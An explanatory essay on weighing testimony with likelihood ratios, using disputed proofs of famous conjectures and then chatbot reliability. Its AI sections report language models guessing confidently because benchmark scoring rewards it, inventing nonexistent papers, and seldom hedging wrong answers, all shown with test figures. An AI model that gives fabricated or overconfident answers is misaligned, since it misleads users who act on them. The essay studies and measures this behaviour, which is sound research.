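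The probabilities in this section can also be read as frequencies. A prior of 50% that the statement on the blackboard is a theorem means that about half of the statements that look similar to the listener are theorems. The student's 40% is the share of false statements of that kind that he would endorse. The specialist's 2% is the share of attempts like hers that succeed.

A famous conjecture is harder to judge as one of a group of similar statements. Gowers proposes that when mathematicians call such a conjecture probably true, they are judging whether certain arguments exist. In his experience, surprising things do not happen in mathematics without a reason. If 7s stopped appearing in the digits of π after some point, for example, there would have to be an explanation. So a mathematician can ask how often such strange explanations turn up. They are very rare, and 62.8 trillion digits show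 no sign of a pattern, so she can be almost certain that the 7s go on for ever, though nobody has proved it.

Judgements of this kind can be reasonable and still be wrong. The constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power π√163 is within a million millionth of a whole number. Someone who knew nothing special about 163 would reasonably think this extremely unlikely, because other numbers built from e, π and square roots don't tend to fall so close to whole numbers. But 163 has a special property in number theory that explains the result, and a specialist who knew of it would have put the number in a different class from the start. Part of an expert's competence is knowing which class a statement belongs to.

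The mathematician George Pólya had described how such beliefs should change with evidence in *Mathematics and Plausible Reasoning* (1954). In one of his patterns, a conjecture A implies some consequence B which would be very improbable otherwise. If B turns out to be true, A becomes much more credible. If B was quite probable anyway, A becomes only a little more credible. Gowers derives both patterns from Bayes' theorem. Since A implies B,

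P(A | B) = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B | not A) × P(not A))

and everything depends on P(B | not A), the chance that B would hold even if A were false. David Corfield, a philosopher of mathematics, gives an example on nLab, an online wiki. Someone with shaky calculus derives a formula for the curved surface of a cone with its tip cut off, and is 50% confident in it. A friend points out that when the height is zero the formula gives the correct area of a flat ring. If the chance that the formula is wrong and yet passes this test is 10%, his confidence should rise to 0.5/0.6, or about 83%.

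Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 4 is the sum of two odd primes, shows why mere quantity of evidence can mislead. Computers have confirmed it up to 4 × 10¹⁸. Gowers thinks that most mathematicians who knew only this would call the conjecture probably true, but would remember that some patterns in number theory fail only at enormous numbers. Mathematicians have also counted the ways to write each even number as such a sum, and the counts closely match what we would expect if the primes were scattered more or less at random. This match is much stronger evidence, because a false idea about the primes would be very unlikely to predict the counts so accurately. Gowers says the match leaves virtually no room for doubt.

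An expert's endorsement supports a claim in the same way as Pólya's surprising consequence, except that the claim's truth makes the endorsement likely, not certain. The support is strong if the expert would seldom have endorsed the claim had it been false. For everyday statements, a listener can estimate how often the expert endorses false ones, because the expert has judged many like them. But a celebrated mathematician may announce a proof of a great conjecture only once or twice in a lifetime, so there are few comparable announcements, and people can reasonably disagree about which ones count.

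## Eminent mathematicians whose proofs were disputed

In September 2018 Michael Atiyah, one of the most honoured mathematicians alive, told an audience in Heidelberg that he had a simple proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Specialists who read the argument concluded that it did not prove the hypothesis. In 1984 Louis de Branges, who had a history of mistaken announcements, correctly claimed to have proved the Bieberbach conjecture. A listener who went by reputation alone would have misjudged both claims. Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture is harder to judge, because experts of high standing still disagree about it and an outsider has to choose between them.

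### Atiyah and the Riemann hypothesis

On the day of Atiyah's lecture, Cook wrote in *Riemann hypothesis, the fine structure constant, and the Todd function* that anyone else who claimed a simple proof would be dismissed at once as a crank. Many people had sent him simple proofs that week, and he assumed the senders were all cranks. He made an exception for Atiyah, who had won the Fields Medal in 1966 and the Abel Prize in 2004.

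Those prizes are evidence for Atiyah's claim, but the base rate for correct proofs of the Riemann hypothesis is very low. Suppose, for illustration, that Atiyah in his prime had one chance in a thousand of finding a correct proof when he tried, and would have announced 1% of his flawed ones. By the last section's formula for claimed proofs, his announcement would have been right about 9% of the time. Newser's *His $1M Math Solution Isn't Going Over Well* (2018) quotes Atiyah as saying, "Nobody believes any proof of the Riemann hypothesis because it is so difficult."

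He was also 89, and the prizes rewarded work he had done decades earlier. His recent record was better evidence than his age. In 2016 he had offered a short solution to a long-standing problem about the six-dimensional sphere, and in 2017 a 12-page proof of the Feit–Thompson theorem, whose original proof fills 255 pages. Specialists accepted neither. If his chance of success had fallen to one in 10,000 and he announced half of his flawed proofs, the 9% would drop to about 0.02%, mostly because false announcements would be fifty times as common as before.

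Readers did not have to rely on such estimates for long, because Atiyah circulated a short paper. His argument depends on a function T with certain properties, and The Aperiodical's *Atiyah Riemann Hypothesis proof* (2018) reported that many had concluded no such function can exist. Atiyah wanted T to agree with a polynomial on every bounded convex region of the plane. Two polynomials that agree on a whole region are identical, so T would have to be a single polynomial everywhere. He also wanted T((1 + f)(1 + g)) to equal T(1 + f + g) for a large class of functions f and g. If g is −f, then T(1 − f²) equals T(1) whatever f is. This is possible for a polynomial only if it is constant, and a constant T proves nothing about the Riemann hypothesis.

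Anyone who followed those lines could judge the argument without relying on Atiyah's medals or his age. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the groups behind Lean certified a proof of the hypothesis found with the AI system Claude. Lean is a programming language in which a small program can check every step of a proof. If the groups are right, Atiyah's conclusion was true, although he had not proved it.

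### De Branges and the Bieberbach conjecture

Ludwig Bieberbach conjectured in 1916 that if a power series z + a₂z² + a₃z³ + … never sends two points of the unit disc to the same place, then its nth coefficient is at most n in size. By 1984 mathematicians had proved this only for the first few coefficients. De Branges, a professor at Purdue University, then said he could prove it for all of them.

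Twenty years before his proof of the Bieberbach conjecture, de Branges had announced a solution to another famous question, the invariant subspace problem, but it was wrong. His new proof was part of a book-length manuscript that relied heavily on his own methods. ThatsMaths' *De Branges's Proof of the Bieberbach Conjecture* (2021) says that mathematicians will probably ignore a claimed proof of a famous conjecture unless its author is well known. De Branges was well known, but according to Purdue University's *Purdue Professor Solves 68-Year-Old Math Problem*, few people had given his work serious attention when he arranged to lecture on it in the Soviet Union that spring.

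One part of the argument was easy to test separately. De Branges had reduced the problem to an inequality about certain polynomials, and his colleague Walter Gautschi found by computer that it held in the cases he tested. Gautschi then telephoned Richard Askey, an expert on such polynomials, who recognised the inequality as one that he and George Gasper had proved years before. They had proved it for different reasons, so their proof could not have been shaped to fit de Branges's argument.

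The rest of the checking happened in Leningrad. De Branges had proved a stronger conjecture by I. M. Milin, who worked there, so the local seminar on geometric function theory was an obvious audience. In his published paper, *A proof of the Bieberbach conjecture*, de Branges describes how E. G. Emel'ianov prepared the seminar for three weeks before de Branges arrived by presenting one of de Branges's earlier papers. Emel'ianov was the first to confirm the proof. He also found a version that needed no background in functional analysis, de Branges's speciality, and Milin and A. Z. Grinshpan accepted that version. The seminar's members circulated a shorter account, and FitzGerald and Pommerenke (1985) soon published their own simplified proof.

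De Branges's record justified doubting his announcement, but it no longer justified as much doubt once specialists in Leningrad had checked the proof. Suppose the proof had a 5% probability of being correct given the announcement alone, and each specialist's approval has a likelihood ratio of 22, the figure derived in the last section from mathematicians' verdicts on short arguments. One approval raises the probability to 54%, and a second, independent approval raises it to 96%. The proof's length probably made the real ratios lower, while the weeks the specialists spent on it probably made them higher. Emel'ianov's version matters because a reader who checks a different route is less likely to repeat the author's mistake.

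Busy specialists can also reasonably use an author's poor record to decide which papers are worth a month of checking. But if every specialist does this, a correct proof from an unreliable author can sit unread for years, leaving him no chance to improve his record. The Leningrad mathematicians checked de Branges's proof despite his record, partly because an exchange agreement had brought him to their city. That success doesn't guarantee that his later claims are correct. He has since announced proofs of the Riemann hypothesis more than once, and specialists have not accepted them.

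### Mochizuki, Scholze and Stix

The abc conjecture concerns whole numbers a, b and c that have no common factor and satisfy a + b = c. It relates c to the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. For 5 + 27 = 32, those primes are 2, 3 and 5, and their product is 30, slightly less than c. According to the conjecture, c is rarely much larger than this product. More exactly, for any exponent greater than 1, c exceeds the product raised to that exponent in only finitely many such sums.

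Mochizuki, a respected number theorist at the Research Institute for Mathematical Sciences (RIMS) in Kyoto, released his proof in 2012. It used inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT), which he had developed alone over about 20 years. The German science magazine Spektrum, in *Streit unter Mathematikern*, describes pages of cryptic definitions followed by very short proofs, and adds that he refused to travel abroad to explain them.

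The dispute is about Corollary 3.12 in the third of Mochizuki's four papers. He turns the problem into one about curves, each of which has a "height" that measures how complicated it is. Bounding the heights would prove the abc conjecture. Mochizuki (2026), in *On the Formalization of IUT*, gives a simplified picture of the argument. He takes two copies of a number system and joins them so that each number in one copy corresponds to its Nth power in the other. The join respects multiplication but not addition, and it multiplies heights by N. Corollary 3.12 then has to show that both heights can be compared inside a single copy, where they agree up to a small error. If the height is h and the error is at most E, this gives Nh ≤ h + E, so h ≤ E/(N − 1).

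The bound is useful only if E stays small. Peter Scholze of the University of Bonn and Jakob Stix of Goethe University Frankfurt spent a week in Kyoto in March 2018 discussing the proof with Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi. Scholze and Stix concluded in *Why abc is still a conjecture* that there was no proof and that small changes would not fix it. They argue that the two copies can be treated as the same for everything the proof needs. Once the copies are matched consistently, the factor N either drops out or returns as an equally large error, and the inequality no longer bounds anything. This is loosely like measuring a table as 100 centimetres and 39 inches. In this analogy, Mochizuki claims to learn something new by comparing the two readings, while his critics think that converting the units properly cancels any apparent gain.

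Mochizuki replies that Scholze and Stix have identified objects which his theory keeps distinct, and so have refuted a different argument. His *Comments on the Manuscript by Scholze-Stix Concerning Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUTch)* (2018) also complains that they raise vague doubts without rigorous proofs. Joshi, a third specialist, faults both sides. His *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy* (2025) argues that Mochizuki never properly shows that there are two or more distinct structures of the kind his proof compares. Joshi thinks Scholze and Stix noticed this problem but wrongly inferred that many such structures cannot exist. He has offered his own repair, which neither side has accepted.

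Mochizuki's papers appeared in 2021 in a journal published by his own institute. He was its chief editor, but other editors handled the papers. Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie* reports that most of the field still regards the abc conjecture as open and IUT as flawed, and that hardly any expert will discuss it.

Two groups are now trying to put the disputed step into Lean. One is Project LANA, which began preparing in 2023 and went public in March 2026. ZEN University's *ZEN Mathematics Center Announces New Project LANA for Computer-Assisted Verification* (2026) lists its five core members, including Hoshi, from Mochizuki's institute, and Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz, who led the formalisation of a difficult theorem of Scholze's. ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026) summarises the project's interim report, issued in July. Many of the members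 still could not see how Corollary 3.12 follows from the theorem before it. In particular, they could not find a clear explanation of why two calculations of the same quantity must be equivalent. They suspended judgement on whether this is a gap in the proof or in their own understanding. The mathematical physicist Peter Woit, a long-standing critic, concluded in *Various and Sundry* that they had found a precise gap.

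The other effort is Mochizuki's own. He considers the logic of the final portion simple, and values Lean mainly as a way to communicate it. In April 2026 he described a five-stage plan. His group was early in the first stage, and he said the code was still too skeletal to release. Even finishing that stage might not settle much. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from stated assumptions, but if the code assumes the comparison that Scholze and Stix reject, the dispute will be about that assumption.

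### How an outsider could choose between them

The philosopher Alvin Goldman considers this problem in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), where a novice has to decide between two experts who contradict each other on a subject she cannot judge. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence she could use: the arguments each expert gives, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of the two experts' expertise, their interests and biases, and their track records. Most announced proofs of great conjectures fail, so before she weighs any of this evidence, she should consider it much more likely that such a proof has a gap than that it is complete.

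She probably cannot follow the arguments well enough to judge Corollary 3.12. Goldman suggests that she can still watch how each side handles the other's objections, though he warns that a quick and confident reply may reflect only debating skill. Scholze and Stix named the step they say fails and mentioned Mochizuki's and Hoshi's dissent in their note. Mochizuki answered at length, but largely by saying that they had misunderstood him. This exchange favours the critics a little. The LANA report favours them more, because a team that had talked with Mochizuki and included one of his colleagues got stuck at the same step.

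**Agreement among other experts** is weaker evidence for Mochizuki's proof than it first appears. In a Quanta Magazine report that Slashdot reposted as *titans of mathematics clash over epic proof of abc conjecture*, one of his supporters counted between 12 and 18 mathematicians who had studied the proof in depth and believed it. If 15 people had reached that view independently, and each endorsement had an illustrative likelihood ratio of only 3, together they would multiply the odds that the proof is correct by about 14 million. But Goldman points out that a follower who would believe his guru whether or not the guru was right adds no evidence. The number theorist Brian Conrad said in 2017 that only people close to Mochizuki had vouched for the proof and that nobody else would do so even off the record. Mathematicians who get stuck on the theory also usually give up, so those left to call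 themselves experts on it are the ones it convinced.

The same discount applies to the critics, because most mathematicians who think the proof is flawed have not studied it and are relying on Scholze and Stix. The silence before 2018 is more useful to an outsider, because if the proof were sound, some reader with no tie to Kyoto would probably have endorsed it within five years. Few mathematicians had attacked it either. Frank Calegari, another number theorist, explained that they held back because they could not point to a definite error.

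**Appraisals of expertise** barely separate the two sides. Scholze won the Fields Medal in 2018, and Stix is a specialist in anabelian geometry, the field from which IUT grew. Mochizuki had proved a major conjecture in that field in the 1990s. Publication in a good journal is normally the appraisal most useful to an outsider, because it means that referees have examined the proof, but here it counts for less. Woit, in *Latest on abc*, called it unheard of for a major journal to publish a proof of such importance while experts publicly maintained that it was flawed. The journal's ties to Mochizuki further weaken publication as evidence.

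As for **interests and biases**, Mochizuki has spent some 20 years on the theory, and his closest colleagues have built careers around it. ZEN University's *1st IUT innovator award winning paper decided* records a US$100,000 award to a paper by Mochizuki and four others. But the mathematics news account mathnews reported that Scholze and Stix could receive 140 million yen if they published their refutation in a journal, so one could suspect either side of bias. They had written it years before that offer, though, and had little to gain from a fight with a respected colleague. Comparing interests therefore slightly favours trusting the critics, mostly because Mochizuki would lose so much more by admitting a mistake.

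Goldman thinks an expert's **track record** may be a novice's best evidence. She cannot judge an astronomer's method for predicting an eclipse, but she can see whether the eclipse happens. Few claims in research mathematics can be checked this way. Mochizuki and Scholze both had excellent records, but few of their past claims resembled their claims about IUT. Scholze does have one relevant success. He publicly challenged others to formalise a theorem of his that he was not sure about, and they verified it in Lean. That is some evidence that he notices where an argument needs checking. A complete formalisation of IUT would let outsiders check Mochizuki's claim as they would an eclipse prediction, without understanding the proof.

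The five kinds of evidence overlap, so she should not treat them as independent. Even so, none of them strongly favours Mochizuki, and several favour his critics. She has good reason to believe that nobody has yet proved the abc conjecture by this route, and fairly good reason to believe that the argument fails. She has much less reason to doubt the conjecture itself. The nLab editors regard the proof of Corollary 3.12 as refuted, but they still list its inequality as a conjecture that would imply abc if true.

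### How often accepted mathematics is wrong

In all three cases, specialists examined the proof closely because the claim was famous. Most published theorems get much less attention, and there seems to be no good measurement of how many are wrong. Maurice Lecat filled a book in 1935 with about 500 errors by some 330 mathematicians, but we can't calculate an error rate from a catalogue like this because it leaves out undiscovered errors and doesn't count the papers that were right.

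The limited evidence suggests that bad proofs are much more common than false theorems. According to a story told by the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota, Olga Taussky-Todd spent three years correcting errors, some of them serious, in David Hilbert's papers for his collected works. She did this without major changes to the theorems, except for a late attempt to prove the continuum hypothesis, which nobody could repair. This is an anecdote about an exceptional mathematician, but better-documented cases follow the same pattern. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours suffice for any map. Percy Heawood found the flaw 11 years later, but the theorem turned out to be true. The gap that reviewers found in Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took about a year to repair.

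But mathematicians do sometimes accept false theorems. Wilhelm Grunwald published a theorem in number theory in 1933, and George Whaples published another proof of it in 1942. In 1948 Shianghaw Wang found a counterexample, which showed that both proofs were wrong. The number 16 is an eighth power in the p-adic numbers for every odd prime p, but it is not the eighth power of any fraction. The corrected theorem includes an exception for such cases.

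The distinction between a flawed proof and a false theorem affects how much an error matters, and to whom. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 1,000 published theorems have flawed proofs, including 5 that are false. An engineer who uses only a theorem's statement has a 0.5% chance of relying on a false result, while a mathematician who borrows a method from its proof has a 10% chance of borrowing from a flawed one.

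In a 2014 essay for the Institute for Advanced Study, Vladimir Voevodsky, who won the Fields Medal in 2002, described errors he had found in his own work. He had written an important paper on motivic cohomology in the early 1990s, and several groups had studied it in seminars and built on it. He discovered that a key lemma was false as stated only when he lectured on the subject in 1999 and 2000, while Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. A weaker and more complicated lemma was enough for the applications. Voevodsky thought the error went unnoticed for so long because readers hardly ever check a technical argument in detail when they trust its author and it resembles arguments they know to be correct.

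Voevodsky's other, more serious error was a theorem about abstract spaces that he and Mikhail Kapranov published around 1990. In 1998 Carlos Simpson circulated a counterexample but could not say where their proof went wrong, so readers could not tell which paper contained the mistake. Kapranov and Voevodsky had strong reputations and nobody challenged them publicly, though other researchers quietly stopped using the result. Voevodsky remained sure that he was right until 2013.

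*From Trust to Verification* (Simons Foundation, 2026) says that no researcher can personally verify every result she needs, so mathematicians tend to rely on people they know and journals they trust. But much of what makes a professional's announcement reliable comes from other people checking her work. She tries the idea on a colleague, lectures on it and sends it to referees, and many flawed proofs are abandoned before the public hears of them.

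In the last section's example, 66% of the hypothetical specialist's announced proofs were correct if she announced 1% of her flawed ones, and 16% were correct if she announced 10%. Colleagues could make that difference by catching nine out of ten of the flawed proofs she would otherwise announce. If they stop checking because her record is so good, her accuracy falls from 66% towards 16% while her reputation stays the same. A listener should therefore ask who else has read the proof, and whether any of them would have believed it on her reputation alone.

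## A chatbot answers a factual question

When a mathematician announces a proof, a sceptical listener can look up his prizes, past mistakes and colleagues. But someone who asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together gets a few fluent sentences and may not know what to look up about their source. Most chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. One advantage these models have over human sources is that researchers can put thousands of questions to the same model and count its errors.

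### Testimony or an instrument reading

Philosophers disagree about whether believing a chatbot is more like believing a friend or more like reading a thermometer, which doesn't give testimony. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, argues that the standard theories exclude chatbots because they assume that a testifier intends to tell people something, answers for whether it is true, and can be trusted in the full sense that makes betrayal possible. Freiman agrees that chatbots meet none of these conditions. But unlike thermometers, chatbots produce sentences, and people form beliefs by reading them.

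Freiman therefore proposes a separate category called AI-testimony. To qualify, an output must state or imply a proposition, an AI system must generate it with no other person directly involved, and receiving it must feel much like receiving testimony from a human. A defibrillator that plays a recorded instruction fails the second condition because a person composed the words. A phone that reads out a text message from Freiman's brother also fails it, because the message is his brother's testimony.

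Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, thinks that whether a chatbot is a testifier or an instrument depends on how the listener treats it. A listener who takes its output at face value treats it as a testifier, and one who works out something else from the output treats it as an instrument. Iizuka keeps a clock ten minutes fast and reads 1:55 as 1:45. The clock is always wrong, but it is useful because its error is constant. People can serve as instruments too. If a man sees all colours reversed and calls the sky yellow, a researcher who has studied him can infer that the sky is blue.

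In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow et al. (2025) follow the philosopher Robert Brandom in arguing that asserting something is an act that only a moral agent can perform. Because nobody can hold a machine responsible for what it does, they conclude that there is a "testimony gap", which limits when a machine's outputs can serve as reasons for belief.

This dispute matters for responsibility. A doctor who gives false advice is responsible for it, but when a chatbot gives the same advice, the people and institutions behind the chatbot are responsible. Freiman calls this a problem of "many hands", because it may be hard to say which of them was at fault. The dispute also matters for sincerity. A listener who suspects a person of lying looks for a motive. If a chatbot has no intentions, it can neither lie nor be honest, so the listener has to ask instead what its developers trained it to do and what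 they gain from it.

The likelihood ratio is the same on either view, because researchers can count its two frequencies for a thermometer or a chatbot just as they can for a person. The same is true of Iizuka's clock, whose reading of 1:55 strongly supports the claim that it is 1:45. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*. On reliabilist theories, which base justification on how reliably a belief-forming process reaches the truth, an AI system can yield justified outputs without understanding or intention.

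Even philosophers who refuse to call machine speech testimony can accept this. According to Freiman, Elizabeth Fricker calls the automated voice at a railway station "fake testimony" but grants that a traveller who learns that it is automated has no less reason to believe it. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, argues that philosophers gain little by inventing new categories and should model AI systems as if they were human testifiers, which would let them reuse what they already know about choosing between experts. Responsibility can still indirectly affect how often a testifier is right. A doctor who could lose her licence has a reason to check her facts, and so does a developer if customers or courts punish it for its chatbot's errors.

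### Why language models make confident false claims

Researchers call a plausible but false statement from a language model a hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, traces hallucinations to two stages of a model's development. In the first, the model learns to produce text like its training text. Spelling follows patterns that appear millions of times, so the model seldom misspells words. But nothing about a minor politician's name indicates when she was born. If the training text mentions the date only once or not at all, the model rates a false date as just as likely as the true one. Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary statistics explains these errors.

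This doesn't explain why later training fails to teach the model to say "I don't know". "Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes that failure to the tests developers use to compare models. Most of these work like an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. Suppose a model has to answer 1,000 questions about birthdays of which it has no record. If it names a random date each time, it will get about three right and 997 wrong, and still score higher than a model that admits its ignorance every time. Developers who want to climb the rankings will therefore tend to produce models that guess.

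A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive to guess. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses k points, a guess with probability p of being right scores p − k(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is above k/(1 + k). With no penalty, any guess that might be right raises the expected score. A penalty of one point sets the threshold at 50%, and a penalty of nine points raises it to 90%. Kalai and colleagues want to change how existing tests are scored. They think that adding new tests of hallucination would achieve less while the old ones dominate the rankings.

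*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) supports part of this account. It finds that eight of the most cited tests, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, all grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for expressing uncertainty. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) presents two other accounts alongside this one. In the first, the cause is training that rewards the answers people approve of, since people prefer to hear that they are right. The second relies on a proof by Xu and colleagues (2024) that no language model can match the truth on every possible input.

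A listener mainly needs a source that rarely asserts falsehoods, not one that is right about everything. Despite that proof, a model can meet this need by declining to answer some questions. Developers partly control how often their models decline, so if Kalai and colleagues are right, models with about the same knowledge could still differ widely in how often they make things up.

### How often models answer when they don't know

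The company Artificial Analysis measures this with *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall launched in October 2026 that covers business, law, health, the humanities, science and software. The test reports three figures for each model. Accuracy is the share of all questions the model answers correctly. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions that it answers wrongly, rather than declining or answering only in part. The net score rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals, so a model with as many wrong answers as right ones scores zero.

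Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, at its highest setting, had the best accuracy of any model, 68%, but a net score of only 46. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Claude answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and left about 10% unanswered or half-answered. So when it didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one about two times in three. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. Those two figures imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and only 5% wrongly.

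| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68% | about 59% |
| Wrong | about 22% | about 5% |
| Declined or answered in part | about 10% | about 37% |
| False-assertion rate when it lacks the right answer | about 69% | 11% |
| Likelihood ratio of a full answer | about 1.5 | about 9 |
| Share of full answers that are right | about 76% | about 93% |

A model that has found the right answer gives a full answer by definition, so the likelihood ratio for the claim that it has found the right answer is 1 divided by its false-assertion rate. Before Claude Fable 5.1 responds, the odds that it will find the right answer are 68 to 32. A full answer raises them only to about 68 to 22, because the model usually gives one even when it hasn't found the right answer. Gemini 4 Carbon starts with worse odds, 59 to 41, but a full answer from it multiplies them by nine. Claude Fable 5.1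 is the better choice for someone who wants as many questions answered as possible, and Gemini 4 Carbon is better for someone who intends to act on an answer without checking it.

The contrast was even sharper earlier in 2026. On the previous set of questions in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model tested, 57%, but a net score of only 20. By the same arithmetic, it answered about 37% of the questions wrongly, which is 86% of those it failed to get right. When it answered, it was therefore right about 61% of the time.

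A low hallucination rate can also mislead. At one point, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B. This model has about a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned, while the largest models have hundreds or thousands of times as many. A model that small probably stores few facts and has a low rate because it declines to answer nearly every question.

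Developers seem able to lower the hallucination rate without sacrificing knowledge. In November 2025, when the test was new, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate, at 28%, and that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had rates more than three times as high. In October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest, at 4%. The questions changed in between, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but one would expect a drop this large if hallucination depends heavily on what developers reward.

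These rates are a poor guide to everyday questions, because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, and the remaining ones are harder than most of what people ask. The test also measures recall, so a chatbot that searches the web before it answers may do better.

### Competence that varies from question to question

A single rating also hides how much a model's reliability varies. In the Harvard Gazette article *When you do the math, humans still rule*, Lauren Williams, a mathematician at Harvard, says that when she asks an AI system about something she knows little about, the answer usually seems helpful and informative. As her questions get closer to her own field, she starts to see mistakes. On questions close to her current research, the system sometimes tells her that the answer is in a paper she wrote, but the paper doesn't exist. She knew these references were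 invented only because they named her as the author.

There are two possible explanations. The answers may get worse near the edge of research, where there is less text to learn from, or they may be equally bad everywhere and she notices only the mistakes she knows enough to recognise. If, for example, 20% of the answers were wrong in every field, and she caught 90% of the errors in her own field and 10% of those elsewhere, she would find fault with 18% of the answers in her field and 2% of the others. A user who judges a chatbot by how often she catches a mistake will therefore trust it most on the subjects she knows least about.

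There is some evidence that the answers do get worse. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, which anyone can download. The models answered 57.4% of specialist questions wrongly, compared with 34.0% of general ones, and the gap was at least 21 percentage points for every model. But more than half of the specialist questions came from TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions. Some of the gap may therefore be due to those misconceptions rather than to the questions being specialised.

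In the same experiment, Sadi and colleagues asked each question twice, once in full and once without the detail that identified its subject. "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Most people would ask which chief. The models asked for the missing detail or declined to answer 34% of the time. When they did answer, their error rate rose from 39% to 52%. A model mentioned that something was missing, or said what it had assumed, in only 27 of 471 such answers.

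Taken together, the same five models were wrong on 29% of complete general questions and 67% of incomplete specialist ones. Their average error rate over all answers would be about 44%, which is much too high for the first kind of question and much too low for the second.

People's knowledge is uneven too, but in familiar ways. A pharmacist who can explain a rare drug interaction almost certainly knows the usual dose of aspirin, so a hard exam can certify someone for easier work. This inference is much less safe with a language model. Iizuka found that in 2023 ChatGPT could translate philosophical English into Japanese but sometimes rendered "defeat", a technical term in the theory of knowledge, as losing a lawsuit. Chatbots of that period also sometimes turned a sentence with a complicated negation into its opposite. A human translator who could handle the rest of the text would rarely make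 that mistake, so the quality of the surrounding sentences would not lead a reader to expect it.

A listener can partly make up for this by filtering the answers she gets. In Iizuka's example, a chatbot is right 60% of the time, and a listener who can tell true answers from false ones 90% of the time believes only those that seem true to her. Her filter has a likelihood ratio of 9, which turns odds of 3 to 2 into 27 to 2, so about 93% of the beliefs she forms are true. If she can tell true from false only 55% of the time, which is more likely on an unfamiliar subject, the figure drops to about 65%. Filtering therefore works best on subjects she already knows, where she needs the chatbot least. Iizuka also warns that a chatbot's falsehoods may lack the signs that help people recognise a human's.

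### What a chatbot's confidence is worth

If a chatbot sounded less sure when it was more likely to be wrong, listeners wouldn't need a filter. A source is calibrated if 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence are true. Chatbots seldom give users a percentage, so Sadi and colleagues recorded the doubt models expressed without being asked, in phrases such as "I think" or "might".

About 75% of the wrong answers contained no such hedge. The share ranged from 61% for Google's Gemma 4 31B to 83% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super. Correct answers contained a hedge 11% of the time and wrong ones 25% of the time, so a hedge cut the odds that an answer was right by a little more than half. The absence of a hedge was much weaker evidence. Its likelihood ratio was 89/75, or about 1.2, which raised the chance that an answer was right from 56% to only 60%.

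The hedges also gave readers almost no sign that the model had guessed part of the question. When the question lacked its key detail, the model had to choose a subject itself, yet it hedged its wrong answers about as often as when the question was complete (27% against 22%, a difference that could easily be chance).

Calibration would not be enough on its own. If these models had said they were "56% sure" of every answer, they would have been perfectly calibrated, but nobody could have told which answers to believe. A listener also needs the models to express more confidence in right answers than in wrong ones. Sadi and colleagues measured how often a right answer was worded more confidently than a wrong one, counting ties as half. The models scored 56%, where chance would give 50% and a perfect signal 100%.

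Other research suggests that the models contain better information about their own accuracy than this. *The System Hallucination Scale* cites work by Kadavath and colleagues, who found that larger models were reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions and could to some extent evaluate their own answers. If that holds for current models, much of the problem is in what they have learned to express. One possible reason, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, is that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones.

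For now, a listener may learn more from a chatbot's decision to answer than from the tone of its answer. In the AA-Omniscience results, a full answer from Gemini 4 Carbon had a likelihood ratio of about 9, compared with 1.2 for an unhedged answer from the five open-weight models. The two figures come from different models and questions. Claude Fable 5.1's ratio of 1.5 shows that the decision to answer is informative only if the model often declines. A user can roughly check whether hers does by asking it about things that don't exist.

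### How people weigh the answers

Even a perfectly measured likelihood ratio is of little use if people ignore it, and one experiment suggests that they may. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, showed each of 377 people in the United States 160 photographs of faces. For each photograph, participants stated how likely it was that the person was over 21 when it was taken. An "AI Assistant" then told them whether the person was more likely over or under 21, and they could revise their answer. Payment depended on accuracy. The assistant was a program that estimates age from photographs, not a chatbot, but this let the experimenters measure exactly how reliable its advice was.

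They gave half of the participants no information about the assistant. They told the other half how its developers had trained it, that it was right about 76% of the time, and that it recognised 83% of the people over 21 and 70% of those under 21. Although this is all the information the odds rule requires, the two groups revised their beliefs similarly. When asked afterwards how often the assistant had been right, the informed group said 68% on average and the uninformed group 67%.

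The disclosed rates show how far the participants were from the odds rule. The assistant said "over 21" for 83% of the people who were over 21 and 30% of those who weren't, a likelihood ratio of about 2.8. Under the rule, that answer should multiply the odds that the person was over 21 by about 2.8, and "under 21" should divide them by about 4.1.

| First belief that the person is over 21 | Advice | Average belief afterwards | Odds rule |
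|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Over 21 | 32% | 7% |
| About 45% | Over 21 | about 53% | 69% |
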